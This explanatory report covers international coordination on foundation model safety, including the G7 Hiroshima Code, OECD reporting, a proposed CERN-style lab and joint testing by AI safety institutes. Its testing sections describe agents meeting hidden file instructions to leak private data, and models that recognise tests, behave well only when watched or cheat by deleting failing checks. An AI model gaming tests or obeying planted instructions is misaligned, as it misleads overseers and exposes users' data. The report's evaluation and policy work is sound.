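# International coordination on foundation model safety: the G7, confidence-building measures and a joint laboratory modelled on CERN

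## Why would governments coordinate on the safety of foundation models?

Governments coordinate on foundation model safety when they try to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI together, instead of each relying on its own laws. There are three main proposals. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), has promoted shared standards for how companies test and monitor their models. Researchers have adapted to AI the confidence-building measures (CBMs) that rivals used during the Cold War to reduce mistrust. Others want an international safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954.

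### Foundation models and their makers

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can be adapted to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021), from Stanford University, introduced the term, which means the same as "general-purpose model". GPT-3, a leading example at the time, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One such model can draft a contract, find a fault in software and answer questions on chemistry, and other firms can build their own products on it.

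Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The money pays for data, skilled staff and compute (the specialised chips and processing time needed to train and run a model). The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few organisations can therefore afford to compete in developing frontier models, the most capable models at any given time.

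American companies lead that group, though the size of their lead depends on the measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models across a set of benchmarks, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the top five places, with a best score of 58. Google followed at 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46, the highest among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, although Moonshot had not yet released the files.

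The gap looks smaller on Arena, a platform where users compare anonymous answers and vote. In late November Google, Meta and Anthropic filled its top ten, and the best Chinese model came 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from a Chinese technology news site. Yet that model was only 39 points behind the leader, so under the usual Elo formula users would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. Arena measures what users like more than what models can do, which may explain part of the difference. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey of the field, put the American lead at 2.7% in March.

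The two countries also account for most of the output. American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 30, as Quartz reported from the same survey. The gap in private investment was much wider, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, but this excludes an estimated $184 billion that Chinese government funds have put into AI firms since 2000. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. An agreement would therefore have to include both countries to cover the strongest developers, in the United States, and their main competitors, in China.

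### Evaluation and monitoring

A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous usually starts with an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which score models on a fixed set of tasks so that they can be compared. Others use red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try, for instance, to get a model to give instructions for a weapon. Companies and governments already base some decisions about releasing models on such results.

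Tests before release can miss many problems. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

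This explains the interest in monitoring, which is the continued observation of models, developers or computing facilities after a test or an agreement. A company might watch for misuse of a model it has already released, and an inspector might check whether a data centre is running the work its owner declared.

### Why national rules may fall short

A country's laws apply to companies and users on its own territory, but harm may begin elsewhere. A hospital in Lisbon may depend on a model that a Californian company trained, and a fault in that model can appear at the same time in banks, schools and other hospitals that use it. Open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can recall downloaded copies and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Strict testing rules in one country give limited protection against a model released in another. They may also prompt companies to move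 to countries with laxer rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage.

Some governments have accepted this reasoning in writing. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call in November 2026. Its text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), says that the risks of frontier models are inherently global and that no one state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. The six did not include the United States or China.

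Competition is another reason for governments to coordinate. A company that holds back a model for two more months of testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues see a similar pressure on governments, which increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important and may hesitate to slow their own developers while other countries press on. Everyone might prefer a slower, safer pace, but no one would want to slow down first. Bengio and colleagues present this cautiously, as a trade-off that countries may face.

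Companies also know more about the risks than governments do. Over 90% of notable models in 2025 came from industry, according to a United Nations University summary of the Stanford survey, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as dataset size and training time for several of the largest systems. Leading companies also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. They have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, including security and trade secrets, but it means officials make decisions without evidence that the companies have.

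Governments also differ in their ability to assess advanced models. By 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Canada had each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests these models and researches their risks. A ministry in a country without one may have little information about a model beyond what its developer provides.

These problems do not all have the same remedy. Common standards help with harm that crosses borders, because they let one country interpret another's test results. They do much less for a government that fears a rival and wants reassurance or proof about what the rival is doing. Where governments know too little about a problem, they can share information or fund research together.

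### From voluntary code to binding treaty

States can tie themselves to one another loosely or tightly. The instruments below run roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Instrument | What a state does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Endorses a list of good practices and encourages its companies to follow them | Very little, since nobody can enforce the code |
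| Technical standard | Sends experts to agree on how to measure or test something, then uses the result at home | Some freedom to design its own tests |
| Confidence-building measure | Notifies other states, shares information or staffs a hotline | Some secrecy, but no capability |
| Joint research | Pays into a common budget, sends scientists and shares the results | Money over many years, and sole control of the work |
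| Binding treaty with verification | Accepts legal duties or limits and lets others check that it keeps them | Freedom of action and a good deal of secrecy |

The categories overlap in practice. A technical standard may start as voluntary and gain legal force once a law refers to it. Confidence-building measures can be informal steps that one state takes alone, but *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) also includes the exchanges of data on troop movements that the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe required. CERN is also based on a treaty, but its members joined to fund research and did not have to give up a capability.

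The last row of the table is the hardest to achieve. Shoker and colleagues point out that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that demand much openness about their capabilities, and even less willing to limit those capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. Confidence-building measures avoid part of this difficulty because they can involve fewer parties and less bargaining, and governments can amend or abandon them. A modest arrangement can later grow into formal rules, but a voluntary code or a hotline does not oblige a government to go further.

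### How the proposals emerged in 2023

All three proposals gained support in 2023, soon after ChatGPT introduced foundation models to the general public. In May, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and started the Hiroshima process, which led in October to the Hiroshima Code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers. In August, Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings of a workshop that adapted confidence-building measures to foundation models. OpenAI organised the workshop with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California.

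Meanwhile, public figures were calling for a "CERN for AI". Chatham House, a research institute in London, names two of them in an essay on the idea. The computer scientist Gary Marcus argued that such a body could do safety research beyond the capacity of any one firm or nation. Ian Hogarth, who became chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, saw it as a way to conduct safer research in a controlled setting without the profit motive.

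These proposals arose separately. The G7 addressed its code to companies, the workshop focused mainly on crises between states, and the advocates of a laboratory wanted public research on a scale that universities could not afford. In November governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and commissioned the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

### The case against coordination

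Coordination has drawbacks even where the reasons for it are sound. Bengio and colleagues list constraints on national sovereignty, less room to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations among countries whose priorities differ. They leave open where coordination is necessary and what form it should take.

France proposed a group to test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents while it held the G7 presidency. In autumn 2026, the United States objected on practical grounds and would not join the other six members in a joint statement, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe. An unnamed White House representative called the plan vaguely defined and expressed concern about unnecessary bureaucracy.

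A leading state may also fear giving more than it gets. Rules that delay new models burden a country with frontier developers more than a country with none, and the delay helps any rival that stays outside the agreement. As a partial answer, Shoker and colleagues argue that safety research is separate from performance research, so states can share the first and withhold the second. Commercial developers already publish some of their safety tests on this basis. However, the two are not always easy to separate. Chatham House notes that outside researchers may need to copy a model to design good evaluations for it, and copying could allow the model to spread before anyone has tested it properly.

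Coordination also risks fixing standards too early. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting before the evidence is in may entrench rules that do not work, and waiting may leave the public exposed. Some rules, for example, decide which models require closer risk management by how much compute was used to train them. But developers can now also improve a model's performance by giving it more compute while it works on an answer, which the training figure does not include. A country can correct such a rule by itself, but if the rule is part of an international agreement, the countries involved must renegotiate it. This objection is much weaker against an agreement on how to report test results, because that commits nobody to a threshold that may soon be out of date.

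Critics of the large AI companies worry that coordination will entrench them. A company with a big legal and engineering staff can pay for a long evaluation that a start-up could not afford, and can send people to every meeting of a standards committee. Chatham House sees a related risk that a joint laboratory could come under the influence of leading developers, because it would depend on them for information about their models. Ten companies signed the Paris call alongside the governments and undertook to help build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also smaller firms such as Cohere and Sakana AI. Some of the companies that governments need to test will therefore help to decide how the tests work. The signatories also promised independent third-party evaluation overseen by national authorities. The value of that safeguard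 will depend on who chooses the evaluators and who pays them.

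## What has the G7 agreed, and do companies follow it?

The G7 has agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and a public questionnaire on how they apply it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have answered the questionnaire, but Meta and xAI have not. Nobody checks whether the answers are true, so they are much better evidence of what companies claim to do than of what they actually do.

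### Why the G7 cannot bind companies

The G7 is an informal forum with no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court. The European Union also takes part in its meetings. Each year a different member holds the presidency, sets the agenda and hosts the summit. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States follows in 2027.

A G7 leaders' statement is a political promise between governments. Companies are not party to it and break no law by ignoring it. A member that wants to compel its companies has to pass a domestic law, and the Hiroshima Code lets each government apply the Code's actions in its own way.

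### From a summit to a questionnaire

The G7's digital ministers adopted the results of the Hiroshima process on 1 December 2023, about six months after the summit that started it. Besides the Hiroshima Code, the package contained guiding principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa welcomed the package as a promising sign of international alignment in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

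The governments had also promised in the Code to develop ways of monitoring how organisations applied it. Italy took this up during its presidency. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 asked for help from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD then drafted a questionnaire. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 20 organisations from 10 countries tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included global technology companies, start-ups, academic bodies and AI compliance firms.

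The OECD launched the finished Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes in *Reporting Framework*. By then the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) had supporters well outside the G7. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) count 57 countries and one region in the process's "Friends Group". Joining signals support for the principles but does not oblige a country's companies to report.

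### What the Code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code) contains 11 actions. The first four deal most directly with evaluation, monitoring and incidents.

| Action | Operative words | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before release and throughout development | "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks" | Which tests to run, which outsiders to involve and what result would stop a release |
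| 2. After release | "monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" | How closely to watch, and for how long |
| 3. Public reporting | "Publicly report" capabilities and limitations | Which new releases are significant enough to need a report |
| 4. Incidents | "Work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" | What counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon |

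Under Action 1, the most specific, developers should combine their own tests with independent external ones, work in secure environments and test at several points, above all before release. The G7 also lists risks to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, bias, disinformation, and models that copy themselves or train other models. However, developers commit only to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate", so a company that ran one brief test for weapons knowledge could claim to have followed the Code with as much justification as one that spent months on it.

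The Code's wording is softer on what happens after release. Organisations "should" monitor their systems, but the G7 only encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider rewarding outsiders who find faults. Under action 4, they should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities with public authorities, again "as appropriate" and with protection for intellectual property. The Code sets no deadline for reporting incidents, so a company could wait several months to tell its government about a serious failure without clearly departing from the text.

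Under Actions 5 and 6, companies should "develop, implement and disclose" risk management policies and "invest in and implement robust security controls", including protection of a model's weights (its parameters) against theft. Under Action 7, they should "develop and deploy" watermarks or similar marks on AI-generated content where technically feasible.

The last four actions are broader. Developers should "prioritize" both research on reducing risks (action 8) and building systems that help with problems such as climate change and global health (action 9). They should "advance the development of" international technical standards (action 10) and "implement appropriate data input measures", along with protections for personal data and copyright (action 11). These aims are reasonable, but a company could do well on several of them and still release a dangerous model.

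### How a company makes a report

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk evaluation and security to research spending. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can answer it if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an allied group of governments), or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The questions were open-ended, and answers had no page limit. A company could write about a single model or its whole business.

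Each reporting organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that OECD staff check whether the country is eligible, whether every question has an answer and whether the links work, but "will not assess or verify the substance". Staff may ask for additional information, which stays private. Organisations must report again at least every 12 months.

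An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire can appear, with its logo, on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand". The listing is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses its annual report, gives inaccurate information or acts against what it reported. Removal is the closest thing to a penalty. However, the OECD does not verify the answers, so it would probably have to learn of a false one from a journalist, a regulator or a former employee.

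### What can a reader verify?

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* quotes one answer on risk evaluation that shows the difficulty. The answer comes from an unnamed company with fewer than ten employees and concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The company assesses each AI tool for "which connectors and tools it can reach" and for what it could do without human action.

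The company's method would distinguish an assistant that can only read a calendar from a more dangerous one that can also make payments, even if both run on the same model. A prospective customer could ask to see the assessments. The answer alone does not show how many tools the company has assessed, whether it rejected any, or whether an outside expert would reach the same conclusions.

The leading developers' reports are longer but have a similar weakness. Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports available by late November 2025 and found that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate measures in place from those they were planning or piloting. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages. Some of the linked documents, such as the system cards published with new models, may contain the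 missing figures, but developers write those too and can change them later.

A report's length is a poor guide to its quality. Among the reports that Bogen and colleagues list, Anthropic's has 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail than they could in such a questionnaire, and prefer to direct readers to documents they control.

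### What the first round found

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. Its main analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 of them. The analysts compared the answers theme by theme and summarised the practices that organisations described, but did not test any models or inspect any companies.

According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, all of the first 19 organisations reported several layers of protection, including technical safeguards, internal procedures and real-time monitoring. Several used red-teaming, and more of them were using AI tools to test other AI systems. Some paid for third-party audits or consulted expert panels. Practices on training data were inconsistent, and only a few large technology companies had adopted watermarks or similar tools.

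The differences between organisations are more informative than the averages. Larger companies tended to concentrate on risks to society, such as bias or large-scale misuse, and smaller ones on risks in their own sector. Companies that sell to consumers often published detailed accounts of their models, while those that sell to businesses tended to give this information to clients privately. A researcher who relied on public documents would therefore know much less about companies that sell to businesses, even if those companies tested their models just as well.

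Bogen and colleagues also found that telecommunications and IT services firms mostly fitted AI into their existing risk procedures and said little about dangers particular to frontier models, while the large enterprise technology companies described dedicated safety teams and automated testing. Small developers often wrote at length about technical tests but much less about who in the company was responsible for decisions. Some organisations did not train models, so there were whole sections they could not answer.

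In a press release, the OECD (2025) concluded that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risks. That may be true, but these were the first reports, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with. Reporting was also voluntary, and companies with good practices have more reason to volunteer. The participants ranged from a preparatory school in South Korea to the makers of ChatGPT and Claude.

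### Which leading developers have not reported?

No reports from Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral AI or any Chinese developer appear on the OECD's public list, which had 25 reports from 2025 and another 35 by the end of November 2026. Amazon reported in October 2025 but had not reported again by then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Google reported in 2025 and probably in 2026. The 2026 list includes an American entry with no company name, and Google's first report is also listed without one.

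Meta's absence matters most for open-weight models, because it has released several. The framework also provides no information about xAI, another frontier developer. Both companies may publish safety documents elsewhere, but readers cannot compare them with OpenAI or Anthropic on the same questions.

More than 50 organisations, including Mistral AI and Amazon, promised to use version 2.0 of the framework when the OECD launched it (OECD, 2026). A comparison of the lists of pledges and reports suggests that only about 20 of these organisations had reported by the end of November. Some of the others may still report before 15 January 2027, the cut-off for the next OECD analysis.

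Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by the end of November 2026, although more than a year had passed since their last reports. The nine included SoftBank and AI21 Labs, an Israeli model developer.

### Version 2.0 and the 2026 meetings

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that only deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its work. It also has questions about AI agents. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, which makes the reports easier to compare and less work for small firms.

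The change has already produced some usable numbers, though they are still self-reported. The OECD found that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. In 2025 an analyst would have had to extract such figures from long answers that companies wrote in very different ways.

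G7 digital ministers met in Paris a day after the launch. In their G7 (2026) declaration, they recognised that AI models may have design flaws or help malicious users with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They commended the revised Reporting Framework and promised discussions on making risk assessments easier to compare. They did not ask any company to do anything new. In 2023, the aim was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". In the 2026 passages on AI, the ministers wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" and left out the word "safe". They gave no reason, and the change may matter little in practice, but the section on risks concentrates on security and misuse.

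The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June. Their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks, and the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices. The statement contains no commitment on testing models before release and does not mention the Hiroshima process.

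Access to American models was more pressing. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice. At Evian the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). Bitter also reports that they agreed on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing models. The growth statement does not include that commitment, and the United States would not back France's plan for a model-testing group later in the year.

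### Is a voluntary code worth having?

The Code is easy to criticise because it is voluntary, companies describe their own conduct, and the worst penalty is removal from a web page. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade press, called the record modest after 25 reports in the first year. Bogen and colleagues warn that observers and participants may come to see the reports as another compliance or public relations exercise if there is no evidence of how companies carry out what they describe.

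Supporters reply that comparable public answers are better than none. A bank choosing between two models can read both developers' reports, and a regulator can see which precautions are common. Participants told the OECD that preparing the reports had helped them coordinate internally and clarify who was responsible for what. These benefits are plausible, especially at companies that had never written their procedures down, but they are benefits to the reporting organisation and do not show that its models became safer.

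Peer pressure is a less certain benefit. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce, which has reported twice, presents openness as a way to compete. This works only if outsiders can tell good reports from bad ones. But University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participating organisations heard objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports, according to Bogen and colleagues. Governments may be exerting more pressure than competitors are. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, while France held the G7 presidency and promoted the new version.

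The Code could also prepare companies for later laws. The G7 intended it as guidance while governments developed more lasting rules, and a company that has already documented its tests should find a later legal duty easier to meet. The Code overlaps to some extent with the EU's AI Act, a binding law, and the code of practice that accompanies it. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes a comparison by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 of the G7 questionnaire cover topics that the EU rules also cover. Of these, 58% had strong or partial alignment with the EU rules, or a little under half of all the questions. For now, the EU rules mainly help companies with the G7 questionnaire rather than the reverse, since companies can reuse evidence they prepared for the EU.

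Some improvements would not require a treaty. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of their reports independent auditors have checked, who the auditors were and what they found. Governments could also consider the quality of a company's reports when buying AI systems. A company that ignored the questionnaire might then lose a contract, which would probably matter more to it than losing its place on the OECD's website.

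## Can countries agree on how to test and monitor models?

Governments have partly agreed on how to test models, but not on what result should keep a model off the market. They have done much less together on monitoring models after release. A shared test is also of little use to a country that cannot access the model, as Britain found in September 2026.

### What a shared test has to fix

Two institutes can compare their results only if they have made the same choices beforehand. The table shows these choices for an imaginary test of hacking ability. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes.)

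| Choice | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A criminal with little skill uses the model to break into a company's network | A test of help for expert hackers would answer a different question |
| Task set | 40 practice break-ins that have never been public | A model that met the tasks in training scores too high |
| Prompts and tools | The same instructions, a command line and 2.5 million tokens per attempt | A model without suitable tools may look harmless |
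| Scoring rule | Average success over ten attempts | Counting only the best attempt gives a higher score |
| Threshold | 60% | A country with a lower limit would reject models that others accept |
| Action | The developer adds safeguards and the institute tests again before release | Without it, a bad result has no consequence |

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the first joint guidance from the international network of AI safety institutes, covers the first four rows. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, and to record the settings, the company whose servers ran the model and whether the model's safeguards were on. It also asks them to adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and take the final score from another, because otherwise they may fit the prompts to the questions.

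The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it sets no thresholds and recommends no actions. It also excludes red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Those exclusions are understandable in a first document, but a government worried about a dangerous model would probably want evidence from such tests most.

Institutes in different countries can run the same test on the same model and reach different conclusions only because they score it differently. Suppose two institutes give a model ten hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. The model solves three tasks every time, four tasks on half its attempts and three tasks never. The first institute averages all 100 attempts and reports 50%. The second counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports 70%. With a threshold of 60%, the model passes in one country and fails in the other.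 Counting any success suits a threat in which the attacker can keep trying, while averaging is better for judging how reliable the model is.

Real models are just as inconsistent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which one model attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. On 45 of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A second model had mixed results on 39.

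### The network of AI safety institutes

The network behind this work is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so any exchange of testing practice with Chinese institutes must happen outside the network.

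The members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. According to DSIT, the British technology ministry, they renamed it in December 2025 after a meeting in San Diego, when the United Kingdom became coordinator. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, and G7 ministers later dropped it from their declaration. The network's mandate also became more technical. Members compare methods and write guidance for the third parties that test models, but the network cannot order a developer to submit a model or delay a release.

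In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and presented the new guidance. They plan to work next on tests of AI agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute).

The United States has considerable influence over the network's guidance, which builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. NIST (2026) said that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Such advocacy is normal in standards work, and American expertise is an obvious place to start. Even so, NIST presented its draft as preliminary and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

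### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint exercises, the first of which was a pilot in 2024. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages. People and an automatic judge, a second model that marks the first one's answers, then scored the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends testing several judges, and varying the wording and language of their instructions, before relying on them.

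The third exercise, from July 2025, was the largest and had two parts, both on AI agents. The first covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, with 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request or ignored the hidden instruction.

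Neither agent did well. The larger, closed-weight model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight model passed between 14% and 35%. In the earlier conversational exercise, the pass rate reached about 99% in the best category. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that a model that behaves safely in conversation may be much less safe once it can act. An agreement that covered only chatbots would miss this risk.

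Singapore again ran the main tests, so differences between the institutes came mostly from translation and marking. Evaluators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some marked doubtful cases as a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to leave them unmarked. Depending on the language, one automatic judge's marks differed from the human markers' in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The automatic judges were usually more lenient, though both were stricter in Mandarin. A gap of a few points between two countries' results could therefore come entirely from the marking.

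The second part concerned hacking, and here several laboratories did run the models. The institutes of the United Kingdom and Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models the same tasks under the same basic conditions. Then they changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues found, somewhat to their surprise, that most changes made little difference:

| Change | Effect on success |
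|---|---|
| Different instructions to the agent | No significant effect |
| Removing one of its tools | No significant effect |
| Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost none |
| Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random | A marked fall for one model, little change for the other |
| Using the harder of the two benchmarks | The largest effect of all |

If this finding holds for other models, laboratories can coordinate without copying every detail of one another's set-up, and should agree on the task set first. But the exercise included only two models and two alternative sets of instructions, and a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens.

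The evaluators also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a failed connection, appeared in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The models may therefore have been more capable than their scores suggest. This is a good argument for joint work, because a single institute could easily have published the lower scores without anyone noticing the reason for them.

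### Who controls the tests?

Members do not contribute equally. In the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, translated the test into Kiswahili and marked the answers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record that the institute ran a model in any of the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, with the exception of the EU's AI Office, which ran hacking tests that others had designed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes this as contributing "deep technical expertise". The United States influenced the guidance but did not take part in the third exercise.

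Sharing the work this way saves money, but Adan and colleagues are concerned that a country can take part without any say over what counts as harm in the test, or any means of continuing once the exercise ends. They do not claim that Kenya was unable to repeat the tests. They argue that access should come with control over priorities, methods and publication. In an agreement among many countries, this matters for practical reasons as well as fairness, because a government is more likely to act on a bad result if its own experts can check it.

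The exercises have also become less frequent. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues still counted three, so more than a year had passed without a new one, and the models had changed a great deal in that time.

### Why a reassuring score can mislead

Even if countries agreed more on method, evaluations would still have scientific limits. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise tests, and this applies to the joint exercises too. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, did so while remarking that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. In English alone, the evaluators counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. These agents may have done harm because they thought nothing was real. It is more worrying that a model could behave well only because it has noticed the test. NAAIMES points out that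 a model may notice a test without saying so, and researchers are still looking for a way to measure this.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once all the leading models score near the top, a benchmark can no longer tell them apart. If its questions get into training data, a high score may reflect little more than memorization. The harder hacking benchmark had the opposite problem in 2025, because the two models could solve very little of it. By September 2026, other models had broken into real outside systems during tests. An international agreement would therefore do better to name a body that can replace the tasks than to list the tasks itself.

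The link between a score and real harm is weaker still. In the leak tests, the smaller model appeared 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which examined the Farsi results, concluded that the model was probably worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi. A regulator who saw only the pass rate would have wrongly concluded that the model was safer in that language. The institute expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improved.

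Models can also cheat on tests, for example by looking up answers online or deleting the checks they fail. Automatic marking encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what a government needs to know.

Secrecy makes these problems harder to correct. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute observes that developers, government agencies and independent researchers already disclose different amounts because they have different roles and interests. The institute favours as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method. But it would withhold dangerous details, such as material on chemical or biological weapons and successful ways round a model's safeguards, according to UK AISI. Keeping test questions private also keeps them out of training data. However, outsiders then cannot repeat the test, and in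 the fields where the potential harm is greatest they must largely trust the institute's account of the results. Sharing the details among a few trusted institutes would help, though countries outside that group would still have to rely on trust.

### How Britain lost and regained early access

Evaluators also need access to the models, and American companies own the strongest ones. Britain's institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving the institute a chance to test it. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States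 had access.

A likely reason emerged later that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

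According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed American official said that the government wanted to examine the models and secure its own systems before partners received them, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the American review had finished in time, or the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

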